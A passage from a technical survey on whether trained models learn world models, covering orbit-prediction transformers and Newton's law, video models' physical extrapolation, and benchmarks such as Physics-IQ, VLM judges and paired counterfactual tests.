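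The chess results also complicate the case for random training data. Against the strongest adversary, the Lichess model made an illegal move in under 40% of games, far fewer than the model trained on random games. The figure rose to 86% when games began with 60 random moves. Balogh and Jelasity suspect that the Lichess model had seemed reliable because its own good moves kept the game in positions similar to those it was trained on. Still, 86% is below the 97% for the model trained on random games, so random games didn't produce the more robust chess model. Perhaps 10 million random games cover too few of the possible chess positions, which vastly outnumber Manhattan's intersections.

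Soundness is a weaker requirement than compression or distinction. In the Connect-4 variant, a model that always picks the leftmost column with room is sound, but its moves don't show whether it tracks the other columns.

### Results since 2024

Changes in training have improved the taxi scores. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer to predict its own next latent representation as well as the next turn. After six passes through the random walks, it scored 0.71 on compression and kept 95% of routes valid with 75% random detours. Ordinary training for the same time gave 0.65 and 85%. Another method scored 0.32 on compression but 87% on detours, so a low compression score doesn't always mean fragile navigation. Beckmann and colleagues found a smaller gain from predicting latent representations, 0.56 against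 0.52 for a network of the same size.

Evidence is mixed on whether training a model to predict several turns at once raises its compression score. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports that it does, but Teoh and colleagues measured a score of 0.64, no better than with ordinary training.

In 2024, Vafa and colleagues also tested eight language models on puzzles about seating three people. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle but scored 0.21 on compression. Given two sets of clues that left the same arrangements open, it often gave different answers about which further clues were possible. Those models are now obsolete, and in newer tests the model usually has to report the state directly. In *Grid-Bench* (2026), a language model is given the starting state of a small world and a list of events, and must produce the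 complete final state. GPT-5.6 Sol was exactly right in 95% of cases after one event and 13% after 64. Its accuracy fell less than it would have if every event carried an independent 5% risk of error, which would leave only about 4% of answers right after 64.

Language models simulate an environment better after training on it. *From Word to World* (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5 on text-based environments and checked whether action sequences produced inside the model would also work in the real environment. The model's consistency scores were between 91% and 96% in three structured environments, but it tended to drift in open-ended ones. Scores also depended on the agent choosing the actions, and were often below 70% with a weak agent such as GPT-4o-mini. The study links these low scores to agent behaviour unlike that in the training data.

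### Worlds without a finite list of states

Vafa and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is that it covers only finite, deterministic worlds. Balogh and Jelasity's method needs only a list of the legal moves after each history, so it extends to worlds with infinitely many states, but it still assumes that a move is either legal or not. On the shaking board, the ball can go either way from any offset, so a test of which moves are possible could not tell one offset from another.

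The natural extension is to compare probabilities. If two histories lead to the same state, the model should predict the same distribution of futures after both:

P_m(future | s₁) = P_m(future | s₂)

Teoh and colleagues had a similar goal. They designed their training to make the network's latent representation a belief state, a summary of the history that predicts the future as well as the full history does.

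A tester would still need pairs of different histories that end in the same state. These are easy to construct for a street map, but two videos of a street almost never end with every car and pedestrian in the same place and moving at the same speed. In a continuous world, such as the planetary orbits that Vafa and other colleagues studied later, the tester has to decide how close two states must be to count as the same. For the rolling ball, that threshold changes near the wedge.

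## Whether accurate prediction teaches the underlying law

Kepler predicted the positions of the planets by describing each planet's path as an ellipse with the sun at one focus. Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that pulls each planet towards the sun and weakens with the square of the distance. For a planet that nothing disturbs, the two accounts predict the same positions. If something knocks the planet off its orbit, the force law still predicts its path, but the old ellipse doesn't, because it describes only the original orbit.

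A learned model that predicts trajectories well might have learned the rule that produces them, or only how such trajectories usually continue.

### The inductive bias probe

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets. The model received only positions at regular intervals, not masses, velocities or forces. It predicted the next positions with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. Even 100 steps ahead, its mean squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming a planet stays where it is.

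To find out what the model had learned besides prediction, they looked at how it learns something new. A few examples never settle what the answer should be everywhere else, so any learning system fills the gaps with assumptions, which researchers call its inductive bias. A physicist would assume that the answer depends on the state, here the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The inductive bias probe tests whether a model extrapolates in the same way:

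1. Invent a quantity that depends only on the state, and compute it for 100 examples.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the model on these examples, then record its predictions for many other inputs.
3. Repeat this with 100 invented quantities, which gives 100 fine-tuned copies.
4. For each pair of inputs x and x′, measure how closely the copies' predictions agree.

If m_D is the copy fine-tuned on dataset D, the agreement is

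I(x, x′) = −E_D[(m_D(x) − m_D(x′))²]

Every copy should make nearly the same prediction for two planets in nearly the same state, whatever the invented quantity is. Vafa and colleagues measured this agreement and compared it with that of an "oracle", a simple model that receives the true state. The transformer did badly, often making similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for very similar ones.

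In a world with finitely many states, the probe gives two scores, which correspond to compression and distinction. A transformer pretrained on Othello games scored 0.70 and 0.62, where 1 is perfect, while a network without pretraining scored 0.71 and 0.84 after the same fine-tuning. By this measure, the transformer had learned nothing useful about the board from predicting moves. But when the task was to judge which colour had more discs, the pretrained transformer was right 95.6% of the time and the one without pretraining 75.4%. A low score on the probe therefore doesn't mean that a model has learned nothing about the state. Vafa and colleagues suggest that the Othello models recover just enough of the board to work out the legal moves. When they fine-tuned models to output the whole board, the incorrect boards often had the same legal next moves as the true ones.

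### The nonsensical law of gravity

Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned the orbit model to predict the force on each planet. With 1% of the true forces in our own solar system as training data, its predictions for the rest were poor. They repeated the test with 10,000 simulated systems and ran a symbolic regression on the predictions, a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. The true law is F ∝ m₁m₂/r². The formulas they recovered included

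F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁))

F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁)

The first doesn't depend on distance. The same search recovered the correct law every time from the predictions of an oracle that looked up the two most similar known states.

The search returned a different formula for each of five samples, all drawn at random from the same test set. If one of these formulas described the model's predictions, the search should have found it each time, so it is more likely that none of them does. The experiment is good evidence that the fine-tuned model had not learned Newton's law, but weak evidence for Vafa and colleagues' interpretation that it used a different law for each sample.

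### Coordinates, noise and a shorter memory

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced the failure to the design of the model. Vafa and colleagues had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate token. Each token starts training with a random vector, so neighbouring bins are initially no more related than distant ones. The model has to learn from the data which bins are next to each other.

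The model learned only a rough map of space. When Liu and colleagues looked for a direction in the token vectors that matched the true coordinate, the best fit had an R² of about 0.86. Plotted along these directions, a circular orbit appeared as four blurred clouds. The force depends on distance, and a model with a poor map can't compute distances reliably. Still, this model predicted positions almost perfectly, so it must have recovered them in some less direct way. Liu and colleagues accept that the map could exist in a nonlinear form, which their test would miss.

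They studied the problem further on simple sine waves, where the quality of the map followed

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 D^(−1.15) V^(1.33)

for D training tokens and V bins. Doubling the number of bins therefore takes about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally good.

The alternative is to give the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Vafa and colleagues had found that this worked less well. Liu and colleagues found the same at first, because small errors built up until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew off to infinity. They largely fixed this by adding random noise to the past positions during training, and the network then outperformed the best token-based version at every amount of data they tried.

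It now predicted accurate ellipses, but it still didn't represent the force precisely. That changed when they shortened its context window, the number of past positions it receives. They trained linear probes to read various quantities from the network's activations, with these R² values:

| Quantity | Window of 100 positions | Window of 2 positions |
|---|---|---|
| Gravitational force | about 0.9 | about 0.999 |
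| Shape and orientation of the ellipse | about 0.998 | about 0.9 |

When the window is long, the network apparently fits an ellipse to the planet's past positions and continues it, as Kepler would. As the window shortens, the network gradually shifts to computing the force at the planet's present position, as Newton would.

The long-window network also predicted more accurately, because a fit to many points is less sensitive to noise. Choosing the model with the lowest prediction error in this experiment would therefore mean choosing the one with the less precise force. Liu and colleagues agree with Vafa and colleagues that accurate prediction doesn't by itself produce Newton's law, but they add that a small change to the design can.

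### What a window of two positions builds in

It is fair to ask whether the short window gives the network the answer. For small time steps Δt, a planet's next position is approximately

r_{i+1} ≈ 2r_i − r_{i−1} + Δt² a(r_i)

The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line at the same speed. The last adds the acceleration due to gravity. A network that receives only r_i and r_{i−1} can get the straight line by simple arithmetic, but has to learn the acceleration to predict more accurately. It does not receive the earlier orbit, so it cannot fit an ellipse to it.

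The window thus builds in the assumption that position and velocity are enough to determine the future, but the network still has to learn the inverse-square law from the data. The same window would also suit a weight on a spring, which follows a different force law.

But the right window length depends on the system's hidden variables, and a researcher who doesn't know them can't choose it in advance. In the simulations of Liu and colleagues, every star has the same mass. In those of Vafa and colleagues, the star's mass varies tenfold, and two positions don't reveal it. The network would need at least a third position to determine how strongly the path bends.

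### If something pushed the planet

Neither group tested the effect of pushing a planet mid-orbit, although this would separate the two kinds of model well. For example, a planet might follow a circular orbit of radius 1, in units where its speed is also 1. If a push makes it 10% faster, its true path becomes an ellipse that reaches 1.53 from the star at its farthest point, and each orbit takes 42% longer.

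A model with a window of two should handle this. After one step, its window contains only the new motion, and the force at each place is the same as before. The new orbit is also well within the range of the model's training data.

A window of 100 still contains mostly old positions, and no single ellipse fits both the old and the new ones. The model's training data included no such history, so its prediction could be a compromise between the two orbits. Training with noise might make this worse. The push displaces the planet by only 0.02 in the first time step, while the noise level that worked best was 0.1, so the model has learned to treat deviations of this size as noise. At the time step Liu and colleagues used, the last old position leaves the window after about two laps of the new orbit.

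These predictions are based on the design of the models, and a network may not behave as predicted. Liu and colleagues only speculate that a model of the force would generalise better to unfamiliar situations. A long-window model could presumably also learn to ignore everything before a push if its training data included pushed planets.

### Whether fine-tuning erased the physics

In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue that the inductive bias probe may destroy the knowledge it is supposed to measure, because fine-tuning changes the network. They repeated the orbit experiment but kept the network frozen and trained only a linear probe on its activations. On systems outside the training range, the probe recovered the inverse-square relation with a correlation above 0.90. After fine-tuning, the correlation was about 0.05. The fine-tuned network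 had come to rely on quantities that stay constant during an orbit, such as mass, and had discarded those that change, such as speed and distance.

Fine-tuning can also make a model look better than it is. In a simulation of a supernova, the original network had failed to learn the dynamics, but fine-tuned versions still predicted the energy with high accuracy, presumably because they learned the answer during fine-tuning.

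The two replies to Vafa and colleagues are hard to reconcile. Liu and colleagues think that the original model never represented the force properly, while Internò and colleagues think that a model of this kind does, but that fine-tuning overwrites the representation. A frozen probe has the weakness discussed for board games, since a network can contain information it doesn't use. Anyone adapting a model to a new task will also have to fine-tune it, so it matters to them if fine-tuning removes the physics, even if the physics was there before.

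A model can also represent a precise regularity that isn't a force law. *JEPA-Anything* (2026) trained a model on simulated orbits and found that the frequencies in the model's latent representation followed a power law in orbit size. The exponent was −1.4991, very close to the −1.5 of Kepler's third law. But this relationship describes whole orbits, so the match doesn't show whether the model represents the force at each point.

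Language models can state a law explicitly. In 2025, Vafa and colleagues gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a planet's positions and ten true force values without mentioning that these were forces, and most of the models' predictions for the other positions were poor. These models are now old. *DiscoverPhysics* (2026) asks agents based on language models to work out the laws of simulated worlds. One agent answered with a short program in which the attraction between two particles falls off as 1/r. An explicit law like this may still be wrong, but anyone can read it and use it to predict how a planet would move after a push.

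### Balls at unfamiliar speeds

With simulated balls, researchers can control exactly which speeds and sizes a video model trains on. Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, trained diffusion models, which generate video by gradually removing noise, on two-dimensional scenes. In each scene, a ball rolled at constant speed, two balls collided, or a ball flew along a parabola. The training balls had speeds from 1 to 4 and radii from 0.7 to 1.5. The tests also used speeds below 0.8 or from 4.5 to 6, and balls smaller or larger than any in training. The models received three frames, enough to show the speed, and generated the rest.

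For a ball moving at constant speed, the largest model's average error in speed was 0.012 inside the training range, close to the 0.010 that the measuring method gives on true videos. Outside the range, the error was 0.427. Increasing the training set from 30,000 to 3 million videos and the model from 22 million to 310 million parameters improved the results inside the range but not outside it.

The models did not learn as a general rule that a ball keeps its speed, which is about the simplest law in physics. In another experiment, Kang and colleagues trained a model only on very slow balls (1 to 1.25) and very fast ones (3.75 to 4). When the first frames showed a ball at medium speed, the ball in the generated video sped up or slowed down towards one of the trained ranges. When the gap between the ranges was narrower, the model predicted the speeds in between correctly. In collisions, it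 also did well on missing combinations of speeds that were surrounded by trained ones, but badly on combinations outside the trained range.

### Copying the nearest case

Kang and colleagues concluded that the models imitate the most similar training example when tested outside their training range. In one test, they trained a model on fast balls moving in both directions and then showed it a slow ball moving right. Sometimes the ball suddenly reversed direction. A model trained only on balls moving right never produced this reversal.

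"Most similar" more likely means closest in pixels here. It can't mean closest in velocity, because a slow ball moving right is closer in velocity to a fast ball moving right than to a fast ball moving left. Another experiment supports the pixel explanation. After training on red balls and blue squares, a model shown a blue ball turned it into a blue square. This happened in all 1,400 tests of such swaps. Kang and colleagues also set other properties against each other and found that the models preserved colour first, then size, then speed, and shape last. Changing a ball's colour alters almost every pixel in it, while turning it into a square alters only the corners. When they used a ring instead of a square, so that changing the shape affected many pixels, the models no longer always preserved colour over shape.

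Later work suggests that diffusion models do something between copying training examples and applying a rule. *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) trained them to draw objects of a given size, position, rotation or number. When asked for sizes outside the training range, the models extrapolated only slightly beyond it, but at all but one of those sizes they came closer to the requested size than the nearest training example did.

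This is harder to test on public video generators, whose training data are unknown. *PhysWeep* (2026) tried with the generator LTX-Video, but only one of 110 attempts to make it show a pendulum outside the normal range of swing rates produced a video that passed the study's checks.

### New combinations of familiar things

Kang and colleagues got better results when every object was familiar and only the combination was new. They used eight kinds of object, four at a time, and kept 10 of the 70 possible combinations for testing. People judged 67% of the test videos physically abnormal when the model had trained on 6 combinations, 18% when it had trained on 30, and 10% when it had trained on 60. For a smaller model trained on all 60, the figure was 24%.

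The amount of data grew along with the number of combinations, from 600,000 videos to 6 million. But the improvement probably came from the added variety, because on familiar combinations the model trained on 6 combinations did almost as well as the one trained on 60 (3% abnormal against 2%). The judges went by first impressions and didn't compare the videos with the true outcomes, so the fall from 67% to 10% shows that the videos became more plausible but doesn't measure their accuracy.

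Combining laws is still difficult for newer models. *Apple-π* (2026) reports that video models generally score lower when several laws apply in turn than when only one does. The models often fail to start each event from the position and speed that resulted from the previous one.

### What pretraining changes

Kang and colleagues mostly trained their models from scratch, so they knew exactly what the models had seen. They also fine-tuned Stable Video Diffusion, which was pretrained on internet video, and it did worse than their own models. Its error outside the training range was 0.91, compared with 0.36 for one of their mid-sized models. In 2024, then, pretraining didn't seem to help.

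The main evidence against this comes from Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*. They fine-tuned six newer pretrained video models on 5,206 simulated videos of a ceiling lamp swinging during an earthquake. The models also received the ceiling's movement and two numbers for the lamp's length, but nothing in the training objective rewarded correct physics. Li and colleagues then checked for a subtle effect, that a pendulum takes slightly longer per swing when it swings more widely. The period grows by 7.1% between swings of 10 and 60 degrees, but this effect accounts for only 0.74% of the squared movement in the training videos. Five of the six models reproduced it after receiving two seconds of a true swing.

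Three models also extrapolated beyond their training lamps, which had effective lengths from 0.81 to 1.51 metres. For lamps of 0.70 and 1.76 metres, they always produced swings whose timing matched a length outside that range, on the correct side. A model that copied the nearest training case would have produced timing that matched a length within the range. The result held even when Li and colleagues gave the models a wrong number for the length, so the models must have estimated it from the picture. The best model, Wan, had a median error of at most 6.3%, although the nearest training lengths were about 15% away.

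Li and colleagues trained two comparison models without a pretrained video generator. These had only about half of Wan's error on ordinary test videos, and they also reproduced the longer period after two seconds of history. But as with the orbits, a model that fitted the data less well generalised better. Wan's timing extrapolated correctly in all 36 cases, while the comparison models managed only 14 to 18. When a scene contained three lamps, the comparison models merged the lamps into one in the middle, where the lamp had always been in training.

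This shows that video models can do more than copy, but part of Kang and colleagues' result still holds, since the models trained from scratch mostly failed outside their training range. The lamps were about 15% beyond that range, while some of Kang and colleagues' balls moved 50% faster than any in training. It is also unclear why pretraining helped in one study and not in the other. The newer models are much stronger, and Li and colleagues froze the original weights and trained only small additions, which may have preserved more of what the models had learned in pretraining.

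Their experiments also include the closest thing to a pushed planet. Halfway through a 12-second run, they halved the shaking, stopped it or switched it to a different pattern, and compared the change in the predicted motion with the change in the true motion:

error of the change = RMS(predicted change − true change) / RMS(true change)

RMS is the root mean square, a kind of average size. Wan's error was below 0.5 in 60 of 63 such tests. Four other models met that threshold in 53 to 63 tests, and SANA, the weakest, in 27. So most of the models responded to a new force instead of continuing the old motion. But they had an advantage over the orbit models because they received the shaking as an input and had trained on many different earthquakes.

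A model that has learned the law can still predict wrongly if it gets the state wrong. When Li and colleagues gave the models a single frame of a lamp released at 60 degrees, two of them left it hanging motionless in all 40 trials, although both predicted its swing correctly when given two seconds of history. Sudden events also caused errors. A rocking block should lose some speed when it hits the floor, but a version of Wan trained on such blocks reproduced only 31% of the loss.

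A simulator can also keep an explicit record of the state. *Learning 3D-Gaussian Simulators from RGB Videos* (2025) describes 3DGSim, which learns from video but represents a scene as objects in three dimensions. It trained only on single objects hitting the ground. When the researchers removed the ground or added more objects, its rollouts remained physically consistent. A fine-tuned version of the video model Cosmos often left objects hanging in the air where the ground had been, and merged several objects into one before they touched. The comparison uses example videos, so it shows that 3DGSim's predictions for these new conditions are plausible but doesn't measure their accuracy.

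## What scores of single generated videos can and cannot show

Most published scores for video models involve no change to the scene. They grade generated videos one at a time or as a collection. Four kinds of score are common, and each needs different material:

- A distribution distance compares a set of generated videos with a set of real ones.
- A frame error compares a generated video, pixel by pixel, with a recording of what followed the same start.
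- A plausibility rating needs only the video, sometimes its text prompt, and a person or VLM as judge.
- A motion comparison also needs the recording, but checks where and when things move.

### Distances between sets and errors between frames

The best-known distribution distance is the Fréchet Video Distance (FVD). A video-recognition network turns each video into a list of features. If the features of the real videos have mean μ_r and covariance Σ_r, and those of the generated videos have μ_g and Σ_g, then

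FVD = |μ_r − μ_g|² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^{1/2})

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and lower is better. With a single feature this reduces to (μ_r − μ_g)² + (σ_r − σ_g)², where σ is the standard deviation. The calculation ignores which generated video belongs to which starting scene.

The simplest frame error is the mean squared error over n pixels:

MSE = (1/n) Σ (real_i − generated_i)²

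PSNR expresses mean squared error (MSE) on a logarithmic scale. For pixel values between 0 and 1, it is 10 log₁₀(1/MSE), so a higher score means less error. SSIM compares local image structure, and LPIPS compares features from an image network to approximate how similar two pictures look to people.

In *Do generative video models understand physical principles?*, Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2025) object that PSNR, SSIM, LPIPS and FVD are not suited to judging physics. For example, PSNR and SSIM are insensitive to whether the motion is correct, and FVD does not penalise physically implausible actions. They built the Physics-IQ benchmark as an alternative.

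### Physics-IQ and its filmed experiments

Motamed and colleagues filmed 66 experiments in mechanics, fluids, optics, heat and magnetism, such as a row of falling dominoes or a match lowered into water. Three fixed cameras recorded each experiment twice, giving 396 eight-second videos. A model receives either the first three seconds of a video or only the last frame of that segment, usually with a text description that doesn't reveal the outcome, and has to generate the next five seconds.

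A program then marks every pixel in the real and the generated video whose brightness changes by more than a threshold from one frame to the next. It compares the marked areas by intersection over union (IoU), the area marked in both videos divided by the area marked in at least one.

- Spatial IoU counts a pixel if anything moved there at any time.
- Spatiotemporal IoU makes the comparison frame by frame, so the timing has to be right too.
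- Weighted spatial IoU also takes account of how much movement each pixel saw, which separates a swinging pendulum from a ball that passes once. It divides the sum of the smaller values by the sum of the larger ones.

The fourth measure is MSE.

No model could match a recording perfectly, because friction and small differences in handling make even two real takes differ. The overlap between the takes therefore serves as the ceiling. Their spatial IoU averaged 0.678, so a model with 0.204 reached about 30% of what is achievable. The original score combines the four measures as

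score = ⅓ Σ (model's IoU / IoU between takes) − (model's MSE − MSE between takes)

with each quantity averaged over the whole benchmark.

In January 2025 the best of eight models, VideoPoet, scored 29.5 out of 100 for physics and OpenAI's first Sora scored 10.0, though these scores are now out of date. Motamed and colleagues also measured realism, by showing Gemini 1.5 Pro a real and a generated video of each scene and asking which was generated. Gemini answered correctly for 55.6% of Sora's videos, close to the 50% expected from guessing, and for 86.9% of those from one version of Lumiere. By this measure Sora's videos were the most realistic, yet Sora had the lowest physics score, partly because it inserted cuts, which the motion measures penalise.

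Across the eight models, the correlation between realism and physics was −0.46 and not statistically significant. With so few models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.9 to +0.4. The result is good evidence that realism was a poor substitute for physical accuracy in those models, but not that the two are unrelated. *PVBench* (2026) also found that some of six newer models led in visual quality but ranked lower on physics.

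### The corrected benchmark and its newest scores

Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-IQ Verified*, audited the benchmark. Of its 198 test videos, 69 had unclear prompts and 59 contained movement unrelated to the experiment. One prompt described a tennis ball rolling towards a rubber duck but gave no hint of its speed. They rewrote the prompts, masked the stray movement, and scored each experiment against its own ceiling:

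score = ¼ [MSE between takes / model's MSE + Σ (model's IoU / IoU between takes)]

where no term can exceed 1.

The ranking of six models changed considerably, with a Kendall correlation of 0.46 between the old and new orders. Wan 2.2 fell from first to third. Better prompts alone raised Sora 2's score on the original scale from 12.7 to 25.3. Sora 2 had scored 42.8 with the original prompts in a single run in October 2025, six months before it scored 12.7. A commercial model's score can therefore go out of date even when the model's name stays the same.

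Scores on the two versions aren't comparable. The highest on the original was 62.6 as of June 2026. On the verified version, *StrucPhysVideo* (2026) reported 45.5 for its own model, the best of 17 in a September comparison. O'Mahony, Olmeda Reino and colleagues (2026), in *K2V*, passed that in November:

| System | Physics-IQ Verified |
|---|---|
| K2V with Wan2.2-14B | 55.0 |
| FLUX 3, large version | 51.1 |
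| Odyssey 3 Pro | 50.0 |
| StrucPhysVideo | 45.5 |
| Cosmos3-Super | 42.7 |
| Wan2.2-14B alone | 32.2 |
| Sora 2 | 26.5 |

K2V relies on a language model for most of the physics. Gemini 3.8 Flash predicts how the scene will develop, an image editor draws a few key moments, and Wan fills in the frames between them. For a row of dominoes with a gap, the language model took more than five minutes to predict whether the chain would cross it. K2V raised Wan's score by 22.8 points without any further training.

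Some of the gain doesn't come from better physics, however. In tests on the central camera, where K2V scored 56.0, leaving out a colour correction lowered the score by 3.3 points. Another 4.1 points came from extra copies of repeated key frames and from freezing the picture once the planned motion had ended, which keeps Wan from adding unplanned movement. O'Mahony and colleagues also gave the smaller Wan model up to six true frames from each recording, and its score rose from 27.7 to only 67.4. A score of 55 therefore doesn't mean that a model gets 55% of the experiments right. Finding out whether the dominoes stopped at the gap requires looking at the individual videos.

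### Ratings by people and by VLMs

Many scenes have no recording to compare a generated video with. For these, Bansal, Peng and colleagues (2025) used human raters in *VideoPhy-2*. The team chose 197 actions, such as juggling or throwing a frisbee, and had a language model write 20 prompts for each. Raters scored each video from 1 to 5 for how well it matched the prompt, and separately for physical common sense. They didn't see the prompt when judging physics, so a mismatch with it couldn't influence them. The main score is the share of videos that received at least 4 on both scales.

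The best model in March 2025, Wan2.1-14B, reached 32.6%, and 22% on a harder subset. These figures are also out of date. The most common problem was violation of conservation laws, such as a juggling ball that vanishes. According to Yu and colleagues, WorldModelBench rates instruction following, common sense and physics in a similar way, using human labels and a VLM trained as a judge.

Bansal and colleagues argue that it is unclear how well Physics-IQ agrees with human judgement, and that its method is hard to extend to scenes with several events. Ratings avoid the difficulty with several events, but they depend on the judge. In the 2026 version of their paper, Motamed and colleagues decided against VLM judges because they weren't yet sensitive enough to violations of physics.

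*PhysicsLENS* (Milkey, Sagar and colleagues, 2026) compared the judgements of ten open-weight VLMs with human ratings of 439 generated robot videos. It measured agreement by AUC, the chance that a VLM ranks a plausible video above an implausible one. Guessing scores 0.5, and the VLMs averaged 0.53 when asked directly whether a video was plausible. More specific questions helped, and on videos without hidden properties, Qwen3-VL-32B improved from 0.55 to 0.75 when the question listed errors such as objects vanishing or passing through each other.

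The same VLM scored only 0.57 when judging whether a video showed a property stated in the prompt, such as a very heavy object. A baseline that used only the identity of each video's generator scored 0.68. A judge can therefore seem to agree with people just by telling good generators from bad ones. Stronger VLMs may do better than these ten, but the same baseline would be a useful check on them. *PhysVista* (2026) tests VLMs both on rating videos from 1 to 5 and on choosing the more plausible of two, since a comparison depends less on how a judge uses the scale.

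### High marks for the wrong future

Even a perfect judge of plausibility would miss some errors. Suppose we have 100 recordings of the ball and the wedge, 50 starting at m = −1 and 50 at m = +1, and four models each generate one video per start. The first model gets every outcome right, but its images are slightly grainy. The other three produce perfect images, but one always sends the ball right, one sends it left or right at random (and happens to split evenly), and one always sends it to the wrong side. For simplicity, the Fréchet distance here uses only one feature, the side where the ball exits, coded as −1 for left and +1 for right.

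| Model | Average plausibility (1–5) | Fréchet distance | Correct outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct but grainy | 4.2 | 0 | 100% |
| Always right-hand exit | 4.8 | 2 | 50% |
| Coin toss | 4.8 | 0 | 50% |
| Always the wrong side | 4.8 | 0 | 0% |

The plausibility rating ranks the only correct model last, because a single video cannot show that the ball went to the wrong side. The Fréchet distance detects that the second model never sends a ball left, but it gives a perfect score to the model that is always wrong, because that model also sends half the balls each way. The real FVD uses many features, some sensitive to grain, so it would probably rank the model that is always wrong above the correct one.

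*PhysicsLENS* found the same problem with real models. Milkey and colleagues gave four video models 30 prompts that stated a property the starting picture didn't show, for example that the tea in an ordinary teapot was as thick as molasses. Human raters judged 47 of the 119 resulting videos plausible, but 34 of those 47 did not show the stated property, including one of the most plausible, in which the tea poured like water.

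One of the four models, MAGI, had the highest average plausibility and the lowest score for following the stated property. Its robot often hardly moved and completed only 6.7% of the tasks. A nearly still video violates few laws of physics, so a model can score well on plausibility even when its robot does almost nothing. Among the other three models' videos, 13 of the 26 plausible ones still did not follow the property. Each model made only one video per prompt, so these shares are uncertain, but the failure occurred in all four models.

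### Low marks for a possible future

Comparing a generated video with a recording would catch the model that always picks the wrong side, but it can also penalise a good model when chance is involved. For example, suppose a ball starts at m = 0 on the shaking board. In the final frame, the white ball (pixel value 1) covers 1% of an otherwise black picture (pixel value 0), and the recording shows it on the right.

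If the real ball goes right, a model that draws a sharp ball on the left gets 2% of the pixels wrong, 1% where the ball is missing and 1% where it shouldn't be, for an MSE of 0.02. A model that samples both sides equally often averages 0.01, as does a model that leaves the ball out. A model that draws a half-transparent ball on each side does best, with an MSE of 0.005 every time, even though no real ball looks like that.

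Physics-IQ partly corrects for this by filming everything twice. Suppose that half of the ball's track lies before the wedge, so tracks to opposite sides have a spatial IoU of ⅓. If the ball goes to different sides in the two takes, the ceiling is also ⅓, and the newer formula gives a model full marks on this measure for either side. If the ball goes right in both takes, which happens half of the times that it goes right in the first, the ceiling is 1 and a video in which it goes left gets a third of the marks. Two takes are too few to show what else could have happened. Rädsch and colleagues reduce the problem by requiring that a person could confidently predict the outcome from the prompt and first frame, but as a result their benchmark hardly tests whether a model generates different outcomes with the right probabilities.

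### Eight levels of evidence

In June 2026, Yu and colleagues ranked the tests in use by how directly each one bears on whether a model helps an agent make decisions.

| Level | Question | Typical measure |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Visual plausibility | Does the video look real? | FVD, human preference |
| 1. Logged-future prediction | Does it match a recording? | MSE, PSNR, SSIM, LPIPS |
| 2. Semantic alignment | Does it fit the instruction and scene? | VLM ratings |
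| 3. Physical plausibility | Does it obey everyday physics? | Physics ratings and questions |
| 4. Action fidelity | Do changed actions have the right effects? | Comparison of outcomes after different actions |
| 5. Outcome fidelity | Does it predict success and reward? | Error in predicted reward |
| 6. Policy evaluation | Does it rank policies correctly? | Correlation with real success rates |
| 7. Policy improvement | Does using it lead to better decisions? | Gain in real performance |

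Yu and colleagues argue that level 4 is often the first real test of intervention. Like the model trained on the cup recordings, a driving model trained on careful drivers can predict every stop at a red light without using the brake signal. A tester can find this fault only by releasing the brake in the model and seeing the car stop anyway.

One of their measures takes the distance d between the outcomes of two actions, a and a′, from the same history:

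Δ = d(outcome after a, outcome after a′)

A tester compares Δ in the real environment with Δ in the model. This comparison isn't enough by itself. If a push moves the ball 4 millimetres to the left in the real environment and 4 millimetres to the right in the model, Δ is the same in both. Yu and colleagues therefore combine the comparison with the error in the predicted outcome of each action.

The ladder has no separate level for changes to the starting state. It places questions about minimal pairs of videos at level 3 because no agent acts in them. But a tester who moves the ball from −1 to +1 is also intervening. A model that gives the same answer for both positions is no more useful to a robot than one that does not respond to the brake.

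Yu and colleagues also warn that the levels aren't strictly ordered. A model that predicts latent representations may produce no images, and so have no level 0 score, but still be useful for planning at level 7. Researchers can test such a model in other ways, for example by checking whether its prediction error rises when it is shown impossible events. A video model can do well on levels 0 to 3 but rank policies badly. Success at level 7 can also depend as much on the reward model or the planning method as on the world model. For models meant to guide decisions, Yu and colleagues advise against averaging the levels into one score, because high scores for image quality could then offset low scores for responses to actions.

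When the video itself is the product, levels 0 to 3 may be all the evidence a developer needs. A prompt such as "a clay pot falls from a shelf and breaks" has no single correct video to match, but viewers will notice if the pot doesn't break when it lands. Plausibility scores are also an easy first filter for simulators. If the ball passes through the wedge, a tester can reject the video without knowing the true outcome, because that is wrong for every starting position.

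## Paired tests that change one detail and check whether the future changes

Three benchmarks from 2026 test what single-video scores miss by giving a model inputs that differ in one respect and comparing the results. FlipTest (Luo and colleagues, 2026) changes one physical detail in the starting picture, such as how far a box overhangs a desk. *What-If World* (Cai, Song and colleagues, 2026) changes one phrase of the text prompt. *CRONOS* (Begiristain, Dünkel and Kortylewski, 2026) changes the camera angle, the surroundings or the object.

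### Scoring a pair

Suppose a model sends the ball right with probability p when it starts at −1, and with probability q when it starts at +1. The correct outcomes are left and right. If the model generates the two videos independently, it gets both right with probability

pair accuracy = (1 − p) × q

and it swaps the two outcomes with probability p × (1 − q). A model that ignores the offset has p = q, which makes these two probabilities equal.

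| Model | Frames correct | Pairs correct | Pairs swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the offset perfectly | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Goes right half the time | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Goes right 90% of the time | 50% | 9% | 9% |
| Always goes right | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Always picks the wrong side | 0% | 0% | 100% |

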